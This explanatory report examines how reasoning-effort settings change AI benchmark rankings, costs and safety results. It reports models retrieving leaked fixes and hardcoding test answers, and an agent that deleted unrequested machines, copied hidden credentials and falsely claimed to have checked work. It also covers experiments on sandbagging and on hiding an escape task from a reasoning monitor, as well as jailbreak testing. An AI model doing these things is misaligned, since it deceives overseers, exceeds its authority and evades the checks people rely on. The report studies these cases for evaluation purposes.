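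### Paying more for the same answer

Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, to measure the cost of unneeded effort. The most extreme average cost was 42 times that of the lowest setting. More typical ratios were 2.5 for Sol on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where the cost of a successful repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Costs rise partly because an agent that takes more steps has to reprocess its growing history at each one.

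Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On tasks Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

Users also spend time waiting. Sun and colleagues valued this time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which raised the cost of Sol's $1.24 repair to $4.62. That assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, but many people who hand work to an agent will do something else.

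A user could avoid much of this by starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only after a failure. With two attempts, this policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, for every model and benchmark. It was cheaper for all eight models on the mathematics and science questions, and for seven of the eight on the corrected repairs. On Terminal-Bench, it cost more for four of the eight.

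Some of that success comes from having a second try. On DeepSWE, Sol succeeded 76.8% of the time when it switched from low to extra-high effort after a failure, at $3.80 per task, and 79.9% when both tries were at extra-high, at $6.04. Raising the effort after a failure also requires a reliable check of whether the first attempt worked. When Sun and colleagues let the models choose a setting from the task description alone, the models did not consistently beat random choice.

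Usage-weighted evaluations are harder to interpret when people switch to high effort only after a fast-mode attempt has failed, because the high-effort outputs in the logs will then come from unusually hard tasks. Their success rate could be lower than that of fast mode, even if high effort is better on every kind of task.

### How effort can change a ranking

Developers often choose models from a leaderboard, and the effort setting can change the order. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) compared 11 models on Ruby on Rails, a widely used web framework. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 requests for new features in an existing application. The team ran the models first at their default settings and then, in September 2026, at the highest settings available.

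| Model | Success at default | Success at top setting | Rank at default | Rank at top setting | Cost of 60 runs, default to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% | 1 | 1 | $150 to $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% | 2 | 2= | $548 to $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% | 3 | 6 | $175 to $191 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% | 4 | 2= | $591 to $902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% | 5 | 4 | $45 to $221 |
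| Grok 4.6 | 15% | 17% | 6= | 8= | $254 to $395 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 15% | 15% | 6= | 10 | Default is max |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 13% | 8 | 11 | Default is max |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12% | 17% | 9 | 8= | $23 to $33 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 7 | $158 to $782 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% | 11 | 5 | $1.69 to $29 |

DeepSeek's figures come from a repeat. In its first session at max it had scored 37%, largely by looking up the application's code online.

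Luna rose from last place to fifth when its effort setting went from medium, the default, to max. At medium, it spent about three minutes on a run and solved no tickets. At max, it spent 19 minutes, ran the application's tests five times as often, and solved the ticket in 16 of 60 runs (27%). If 5% of Luna's real work ran at max and the rest at medium, its usage-weighted success rate on these tickets would be 1.3%, and a score of 27% would badly mislead most of its users.

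GLM and Kimi ranked lower when models were compared at maximum effort. Their own scores didn't change because they already run at max by default. A ranking by defaults compares their highest setting with OpenAI's medium. It fairly reflects what people get if they don't change the settings, but it is a poor guide to how the models would compare at their highest settings.

The top settings also add different amounts of reasoning. Kryukov and colleagues found that max raised the reasoning tokens in each step by three to eight times for OpenAI's models and by about 60% for Claude Opus, while Gemini's highest setting raised them by only 3%. Gemini's fall from third to sixth is therefore weak evidence about what happens when it thinks longer. It succeeded in three fewer of its 60 runs than at the default, and all three losses were on tickets it had solved in two out of three attempts at the default,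 so this could easily be bad luck. If it had scored 28% again, it would still have fallen to joint fourth, because Opus 5 overtook that score and Sol matched it. The three lost runs account for the rest of the fall to sixth.

Astra's 11 additional successes are harder to attribute to chance, although 20 tickets from one application are a narrow sample of programming work. Fable succeeded in 19 runs at each setting. It failed the same tickets at both settings and took about twice as long at max.

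### Plotting scores against tokens, cost or time

A leaderboard with one number per model can reflect only one effort setting, and any choice of setting will favour some models. In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single numbers hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposed plotting a model's performance against the computation it uses. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a curve and comparing model generations at equal budgets.

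A chart of performance against effort can show effort as tokens, money or time, and the choice affects which models look comparable. In the Rails test, Luna at max and Fable at its default had similar results despite their different settings. Their runs took 19 and 23 minutes and succeeded 27% and 32% of the time. But a run cost about $0.49 with Luna and $9.13 with Fable. Tokens are useful for studying how a model scales, but tokens from different models have different prices and take different times to produce. Prices also change, so a cost chart needs a date.

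Most of these charts use a logarithmic axis for computation, so each equal step to the right multiplies the amount used. This can make progress look less expensive than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart means the cost rises roughly exponentially as the score increases. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds ten points, a model that scores 50% on a $1 budget needs $10 to reach 60% and $100 to reach 70%. The line must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100%.

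Sometimes a reader needs one number anyway. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several ways of getting one from a curve s(x), where s is the score and x is the expenditure:

- The score at a fixed budget. This suits a buyer who knows how much there is to spend, and it is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens early.
- The score where the curve levels off. This comes closest to a best-effort result, but it doesn't exist if the curve keeps rising.
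- The lowest expenditure that reaches a chosen score. This shows how prices fall over time, but it gives no answer for a model that never gets there.
- The score after allowing for cost. The evaluator specifies how much a better result is worth, finds the expenditure with the best balance for each model and compares the models there.

The Rails results show how the last method works. At max, Astra had 11 more successes for an extra $248, or about $23 each, so max is worth using only if the programmer values a finished ticket at more than that. If the programmer has to wait the extra 15 minutes per run, the threshold rises to about $68 at the wage Sun and colleagues used. For Opus 5 the threshold is about $78 before counting any waiting, and for Fable max isn't worth using on these tickets, however much the programmer values a finished one. People with different work can therefore sensibly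 use different modes of the same model, and no single point on the curve represents them all.

Some publishers now report effort, cost or time alongside scores. Ruby on Rails' current leaderboard, *Rails is built for AI*, lists each model with its effort setting and plots accuracy against the mean cost of a run. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These results cover only one time per model, so they don't show how Sol would score at 40 minutes.

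A curve can also mislead if the reader doesn't know how the evaluator drew it. McFadyen and colleagues let each model work up to a large limit and recorded when it first reached its best answer. The score they give for 1 million tokens is what a model had achieved by that point in a much longer run. METR points out that a separate run with a limit of 1 million would give the same score only if the model worked the same way under both limits. A model that knows its budget may plan differently, as a person would with a day for a job instead of a week. METR considers the size of this effect unclear. Until someone measures it, an evaluator who wants to know how a low-effort mode performs should run that mode rather than read its score off the early part of a high-effort run.

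## Is a model safer when it thinks longer?

The evidence suggests that thinking longer reduces some kinds of harm, but for others the slowest mode does worst. Many people assume that a model's most deliberate mode is its safest, since a model that reasons before it answers can identify a harmful request or a next step that would go too far. If longer thinking always made a model safer, an evaluator could test the fastest mode alone and know that every other mode was at least as safe.

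### Harmful aims that are hard to spot

Extra effort has helped most clearly where a model had to work out that something was harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), 15 models avoided carrying out a harmful aim at least 95% of the time on average when a passage stated it. When they had to infer the aim from texts of up to 64,000 tokens in which no single passage stated it, the figure fell to between 42% and 55%, depending on the length of the text.

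Fu and colleagues then varied the effort setting of GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They report that its average safety ratio, the share of responses that do not fulfil the harmful aim, rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. A second language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so partial help counted as safe.

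The low-effort average that Fu and colleagues report does not fit their other results. At low effort, the ratio was 72% for the shortest texts and 12% for the longest. Even if the middle length had scored 0%, the three would average 28%, which is higher than the reported average. The improvement still looks solid, because at high effort the ratio rose to 92% on the shortest texts and 63% on the longest.

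The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests that more effort helped by making the model better at recognising harm. On texts of 16,000 tokens at low effort, only 7% of its responses were safe, and in 72.7% of cases it worked out the aim but did not recognise it as harmful. At high effort, 76% of responses were safe, and the share of cases where it understood the aim but missed the harm fell to 13.0%. Fu and colleagues caution that reading the reasoning cannot prove that better recognition caused the whole improvement.

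These prompts are attacks, so the percentages don't measure how often the models do harm in ordinary use. An attacker also might not choose low effort, since a high-effort answer may be more useful when the model does give one. GPT-oss-120b gave harmful answers 35.4% of the time at medium effort and 19.6% at high. If a harmful answer at high effort did about 1.8 times as much damage on average, the total harm would be the same at both settings.

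### Refusing more or judging better

A model that refused every request would have a safety ratio of 100%, but nobody would use it. Fu and colleagues found that two safety-trained versions of a small model were safer but also refused more harmless requests. The original model's safety ratio on the inferred aims was 34.2%, while the two versions scored 55.0% and 82.3%. In a separate test, the original refused 1.6% of harmless requests, while the two versions refused 36.4% and 41.2%.

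In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority decision to refuse or comply was the same with and without thinking for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both types when it used thinking. Three complied more often with both, while GPT-oss-20b refused both more often.

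Whether a model refuses or answers seems to be mostly settled before its visible thinking begins. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the classifier correctly identified the refused one 84–95% of the time.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had each model write eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.19. So the last four fifths of the reasoning rarely changed whether the model refused, even though the text often appeared to weigh both sides.

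In both studies, GPT-oss-20b gave fewer harmful answers when it thought more. Some of that gain may come from general caution. Fu and colleagues found that the model handled harmless versions of their material almost perfectly, but they tested this across text lengths, not effort settings.

The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A model can decide to refuse a plainly harmful request as soon as it has read it, so more thinking adds little. But if the model must first work out what a long text implies, it can't refuse for the right reason until it has done so. Ri and colleagues also mostly compared thinking with no thinking in fairly small models, so their results are weaker evidence about raising effort from high to max in the largest models.

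### Confident wrong answers

Real models often give no fewer false answers when they think longer, unlike the invented assistant at the start. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. On SimpleQA, one of the tests, the share of questions answered wrongly rose as reasoning grew longer, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-oss-20b.

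When the models thought longer, most of their new false answers were to questions they had previously declined to answer. On SimpleQA, this was true of 95.0% of GPT-oss-20b's new false answers. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented details to support the date, which was wrong. Extra computation can make a model more willing to guess, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it cannot supply a fact the model never learned and cannot infer from the question.

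A test that reports only accuracy would not show whether a model gives more false answers when it thinks longer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at low effort and gets 30 right, then answers 70 at high effort and gets 33 right. Its accuracy rises by three points, but its false answers rise from 10 to 37.

The effect is not universal. Grok-3 mini's rate of false answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points at higher effort, almost entirely because it declined more questions. Zhao and colleagues also note that some thinking can help compared with none, even where more thinking does not.

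Newer models show much smaller changes on a different kind of test. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks a model's statements against a known reference world, found that GPT-5.5 was wrong 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at max effort. Its errors about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%, while most other categories hardly changed. An evaluator would get nearly the same overall error rate for each of these two models at any setting, but that rate wouldn't show Sonnet's increase in causal errors.

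### When the world doesn't wait

In most tests, nothing happens while the model thinks, but a robot in a street has to deal with whatever changes in the meantime. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles keep moving and traffic lights keep changing while the model reasons. The model guides an agent along pavements and crossings by choosing one short move, turn or wait at a time.

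Delay is dangerous because someone can walk into the agent, or a vehicle can hit it, before it decides what to do, and because the scene may have changed by the time it acts. Claude Fable 5.1 took 2.8 seconds per decision at low effort and 51.9 seconds at max. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 4 metres in 2.8 seconds and about 73 metres in 51.9 seconds.

Xu and colleagues ran eight models at three effort settings each, on the same 36 routes in the busiest version of the city. The table gives the average number of collisions per run.

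| Model | Lowest setting tested | Middle setting | Highest setting | Seconds per decision, middle to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 | 29.8 | 51.8 | 7.7 to 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 9.3 to 13.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 64.9 | 5.8 to 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 46.6 | 5.2 to 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 | 33.0 | 81.2 | 12.6 to 36.7 |
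| DeepSeek V4 Flash (vision version) | 55.2 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 42.8 to 66.4 |
| Inkling | 29.8 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 to 49.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 | 78.4 | 90.1 | 38.2 to 53.1 |

Every model had more collisions at its highest effort setting than at its middle one. Five models had the fewest collisions at their lowest setting, while Sol, Fable and Sonnet had the fewest at their middle setting. This was medium effort for Sol and high effort, the default, for the two Claude models.

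Sol did better at medium effort than at low or max. At low effort it made 72.9 decisions per run at 10.2 seconds each, or about 744 seconds of thinking. At medium it needed only 60.2 decisions and spent slightly less time on each, for a total of about 560 seconds. At max it made even fewer decisions, but they were slow enough to bring the total back up to about 700 seconds. Sol also had the most collisions at low effort and the fewest at medium. The difference in collisions between medium and max is small enough to be chance, because Sol's average moved by about two collisions when Xu and colleagues changed the random set-up on eight of the routes. Fable's increase from 18.9 to 64.9 is much harder to dismiss as chance.

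The models' decisions often improved with longer thinking. Between the default and the highest setting, collisions while the agent was moving fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run across the eight models, but collisions while it was thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. If the simulator had counted only collisions while the agent was moving, the highest setting would have looked slightly safer. Xu and colleagues had told the models that the world would keep moving and that longer reasoning increased the risk.

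The collision counts overstate the number of separate accidents, because one prolonged contact can register several times. Most of the collisions were with pedestrians, while a collision with a vehicle ended the run. Vehicle collisions ended 17 of 288 runs at the default settings and 14 at the highest, so there is no sign that the extra thinking led to more of the most serious crashes. Still, almost every run had safety problems, whatever the setting.

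A test that pauses the simulator while a model reasons can't show the danger of slow reasoning. At the default settings, the same eight models averaged 3.3 collisions when the simulator paused and 40.7 when it kept running, although the instructions about timing also differed between the two conditions. Evaluators who want to know whether a mode is safe for a robot therefore need to measure its delay as well as its decisions.

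### Looking up the answer

Effort can also change how a model approaches a task. In the software-repair tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol read the leaked official repair on 7 of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 33 at extra-high effort.

In one run at extra-high effort, Sol worked on its own repair, then searched the project's history and found the official one. It overwrote its file with the official version, checked that the two matched exactly, and submitted it. With reasoning off, Sol solved the same task from the description and the code, using 15 model calls instead of 27.

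In the corrected version of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to find an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but the restrictions stopped it each time. Extra-high effort no longer gave Sol any advantage over low on this version.

This is cheating only if it broke a rule, and Sun and colleagues describe technical restrictions but no instruction against looking things up. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug will normally use the fix, and an employer would want them to. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original set-up gave the agent access to the whole project history. OpenAI, which had encouraged others to adopt the benchmark, later audited it for flaws too.

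*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) described an agent that obtained a benchmark's hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code, which passes the test without repairing anything. Jain's audit for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, also found that Claude Opus 4.8 at the max setting had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful repairs.

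Jain compared scores with and without access to the answers at several effort settings. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, access raised Opus 4.8's score by 5.2 points at low effort, 4.0 at medium, 3.8 at high, 8.2 at extra-high and 9.1 at max. It raised GPT-5.5's score by 1.1 points at medium and 3.4 at extra-high. The benefit was largest at the top settings but did not grow steadily with effort. Cursor reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro without access, which makes it less likely that the audit was marketing.

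Sol was able to read the fixes, which is a flaw in the benchmark for anyone using the score to judge programming ability, and the corrected version repairs much of it. The rise from 7 tasks to 33 is still a real finding about conduct, because the tasks and tools were the same and only the effort setting changed. An evaluator could test whether the rise is also a sign of misconduct by forbidding the model to look up answers, leaving them within reach, and counting how often it breaks the rule at each setting.

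### Actions nobody authorised

Outside benchmarks, the evidence on effort and misaligned actions is mostly incidents. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, summarises several that OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6. When the model could not find the virtual machines a user had told it to delete, it deleted others and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it searched for hidden login credentials and copied them between machines to restart a job. It also wrote in a research draft that it had checked an equation when it had not.

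According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI attributes such actions to persistence, which increases at high effort and with instructions that stress carrying on. That is plausible, and Jain likewise found that attempts to retrieve answers increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The prompt therefore matters as well as the mode.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with effort, but a handful of incidents can't establish how often misaligned actions occur at each effort setting. High-effort runs also tend to be longer, so even if the risk per action were the same at every setting, they would be more likely to contain a harmful action.

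More checking doesn't necessarily prevent a model from causing damage. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history, which removed a change it was supposed to preserve. The lower-effort run passed. Each setting was run only once, so the result shows only that careful-looking work can still cause damage.

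### Whether one mode can stand for the worst case

The results for GPT-oss-20b alone show that no single mode gives an upper bound on harm. At low effort, the model was most likely to carry out an aim hidden in a long text, but at higher effort it gave many more false answers. Testing it only at low or only at high effort would therefore understate one of these problems. The worst setting for collisions also differed between models, with low the worst for Sol and max the worst for Fable.

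An evaluator therefore has to look for the worst mode separately for each kind of harm. When several modes answer the same prompts, the highest harm rate among them is at least as high as any usage-weighted average. It is therefore a cautious estimate for ordinary users, provided the prompts resemble theirs and the evaluator hasn't left out a worse mode that people use.

An attack's success rate in a single mode can understate the risk from attackers, who can try one mode after another. If an attack works 20% of the time in one mode and 10% in a second, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries both succeeds 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of the time.

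According to its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these cover "the vast majority of usage". It tests capabilities at maximum effort. Testing at low settings is a sensible way to look for harm that a model fails to recognise when it answers quickly, but it is poorly suited to finding the persistence that OpenAI, by NeuralTrust's account, associates with high effort.

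## Why test the strongest mode?

The case for testing a model in its best-effort mode concerns harms so severe that a single success would matter, such as a working attack on a widely used web browser. It has four steps:

1. A dangerous ability matters if anyone who would misuse it can reach it.
2. A person determined to misuse a model will look for the mode that works best and use that one.
3. Their chance of success therefore depends on the best mode within their reach, and the existence of weaker modes doesn't lower it.
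4. So the share of ordinary outputs that come from the best mode tells an evaluator little about the risk.

Suppose mode m succeeds at the dangerous task with probability p(m) and costs c(m) to run. For an attacker with a budget of B, the relevant figure is the largest p(m) among the modes with c(m) ≤ B. This figure doesn't depend on each mode's share of ordinary use.

Safeguards also affect what attackers can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's models would write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security workers. An ordinary user may therefore get very little help with exploits, even at max effort.

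Evaluators test models without safeguards because safeguards can fail, and they want to learn what an attacker would gain by getting past them. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak for that model that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. Four private organisations later tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

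The argument also applies only when somebody chooses the mode. OpenAI plans for a second kind of harm, where the model takes a damaging action that nobody asked for. The number of such accidents depends on how much work each mode does, so usage shares matter for this kind of harm.

### Expensive abilities get cheaper

Testing the strongest mode shows what others may be able to afford later, even if only a government could afford it today. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, estimates the cost of each successful attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's cost per success on Irregular's long hacking tasks was 2.7 times lower than GPT-5.4's. Less than five months later, Irregular put Astra's cost at roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models. If Astra's tokens cost twice as much, an attacker would save only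 about a third.

A lower price can make an attacker much more likely to succeed even if the model gets no better at a single attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $400 and works 5% of the time. Someone with $10,000 can make 25 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. If the price falls to a third, the same money buys 75 attempts and the chance rises to about 98%.

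Real attempts are not fully independent. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If each attempt had an independent two-in-three chance on every task, it would have succeeded 99.6% of the time with five, so some tasks must be much harder for the model than others. Repeated failures may also alert the target, which OpenAI gives as one reason to measure how consistently a model succeeds on a single try.

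A best-effort test can reveal a dangerous ability while it is still slow and expensive, before it appears in the mode most people use and many people have it. For the warning to be useful, the evaluator has to report the cost along with the score, because an attack that costs $500 calls for a faster response than one that costs $5 million.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro modes

OpenAI has repeatedly sold a stronger way of running a model than the one it fully evaluated. The complaint goes back to at least December 2024, when thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that many of the published tests covered neither the released version of o1 nor o1 pro. An OpenAI employee had confirmed that some results came from an earlier version and said that the released model was better. This was meant to reassure users, but it is a poor defence of testing an earlier version for dangerous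 abilities.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the whole point of calling it a "system card" is that the model isn't the only thing that matters.

With GPT-5, OpenAI made it a general rule to apply the thinking model's safety results to the pro setting too. It made an exception for biology, because the thinking model was close to the company's "High" capability threshold in that area and parallel computation could raise the scores further.

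The dispute grew in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics found no public safety tests of Pro, which they thought was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. One of them had noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark with GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored noticeably higher, and there were no published safety results to compare its scores with.

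These critics thought GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They objected to the precedent and to researchers getting a false picture of what the best models could do. After readers pointed out the earlier history, the critics accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it. They still wanted a small independent team to test such modes soon after release.

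OpenAI's rule makes the most sense for refusals. A model that always refuses a request will still refuse it when run eight times in parallel. But if it complies 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts complies. The user's answer then depends on how the system picks or combines the attempts. Pro could be less safe than the thinking model if the system picks the most helpful answer, or safer if it picks the most cautious one.

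The rule is harder to defend for capability because Pro does better on difficult work, which is why people pay for it. OpenAI kept the general rule in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 but evaluated Pro separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". The table gives three of the results. Those for DNA design and protein binding come from OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6.

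| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Designing DNA that binds to chosen proteins | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Switching to Pro added about five times as many points on biochemistry as moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 did, but it added none on protein binding. Pro also scored 81.67% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the expert baseline is 80%. GPT-5.5 fell below that baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals. The test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by only one question. That margin is weak evidence of a real difference, but a developer that uses thresholds needs to know when a stronger mode crosses one.

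thezvi thought the proxy rule was fine in most cases but noticed that GPT-5.4 Pro was missing from the comparisons. Without it, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking came from the new model and how much from the stronger mode. If GPT-5.4 Pro had outscored its own Thinking version by the same 6.94 points on biochemistry, the improvement from one Pro to the next would have been only 1.35 points.

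OpenAI also had a good reason to skip testing Pro on one set of hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 had already scored close to the maximum, so a Pro result could hardly have changed the conclusion. Skipping the stronger mode is also reasonable when a weaker mode scores so far below a threshold that no plausible gain would reach it. When the weaker mode scores near a threshold, as GPT-5 did in biology, the stronger mode needs its own test.

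### How OpenAI tested GPT-6

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also promised a Pro version for paying users (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI gives no separate scores for Pro in its written discussion of Astra's capability results, but for the most serious cyber tests it used a set-up that went well beyond one model thinking for a long time.

OpenAI's experts ran Astra at an effort level called Ultra, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. They asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

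Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped the test after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

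Later that month OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and have a setting for how long to work. The underlying model was the same, but this time OpenAI tested the new system separately. It varied the time budget from four minutes to a simulated year and found little effect on how often Astra tried to get around a warning, which happened in 17.2% of runs at four minutes and 15.0% at a year.

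The number of tasks mattered more. In another test, Astra had to handle a series of related tasks while keeping to the limits of each. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. A longer series offers more chances for a mistake, so Astra didn't necessarily become more careless. But results from short runs would still have been a poor proxy for an agent that people leave running for weeks.

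### Drawing out a model's full ability

Selecting the highest effort setting is one part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, compute or training. A model can also fail because the test gives it the wrong tools. When METR tested o1 in 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and 42 of those failures are spurious, fixing half of the spurious failures would raise its score from 40% to 61% without any extra thinking.

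Refusals can hide an ability too. On the test of laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, well below the 80% baseline, but it had refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That estimate is deliberately cautious, because Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had not trained to refuse.

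A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it sandbags by choice. But they do show that a low score at the highest effort doesn't prove low ability, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged.

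Some dangerous abilities are stronger at lower effort than at the highest setting. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work along with a secret task, which was to escape from a restricted environment. Astra was better at hiding the secret task from a monitor that read its reasoning when it ran at lower effort. OpenAI's explanation is that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reveal the secret. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful escape.

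This makes it hard to call any result a maximum. In its August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its maximum-effort tests as a way "to get an upper bound", but later calls the results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more capability. The two statements are compatible if "upper bound" means only the highest result across the effort settings in a given set-up.

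thezvi had complained about this in 2024: OpenAI was offering a lower bound when a decision to release a model needs an upper one. A success proves that the model can do something, but a failure proves only that it didn't do it in that test. No amount of testing removes this asymmetry. A developer can allow for it by acting before a model reaches the danger level, as OpenAI did when it applied its High-level biology safeguards to GPT-5's thinking model without definitive evidence that they were necessary.

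### How much computation is enough?

An evaluator can always add more tokens, tools or attempts, so best effort has no fixed upper limit. As in UK AISI's study of inference budgets, GPT-5.5's cyber results were still rising at the institute's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at a short task and 100 million per simulated network attack. Nobody can test the strongest mode if it means the best result that any amount of computation could produce.

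Evaluators can test up to a stated budget instead. They decide which attackers worry them, estimate how much money, time and skill those attackers have, and look for the best result the model can achieve within those limits. A lone criminal and a state agency would need separate tests. The budget should leave room for falling prices. If the cost of a success drops to a third with each generation of models, testing at three times an attacker's present budget gives about one generation's warning.

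Few attackers can afford the most extreme budgets in these tests, but more could afford 100 million tokens. At the launch prices The Next Web reports for Astra, that many tokens would cost $1,000 if they were all input and $5,000 if they were all output. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks in one of ten attempts. Ten such attempts at Astra's prices would cost at most $50,000, which an organised criminal group could pay. If the true success rate was one in ten, an evaluator who ran the test only once would have had a 90% chance of missing the ability.

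The budget can also affect which of two models looks more dangerous. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a success rate of 30.3% and the newer GPT-6 Sol reached 22.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used substantially more tokens to reach its maximum, and GPT-6 Sol did better when both used the same number. An attacker would therefore prefer the older model only if they could afford the extra tokens.

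A developer could abuse this method by choosing a budget small enough for its model to pass. Developers should therefore explain which attackers the budget represents and publish results at several budgets. Readers who expect attackers with larger budgets can then see whether the attack success rate was still rising at the highest budget tested.

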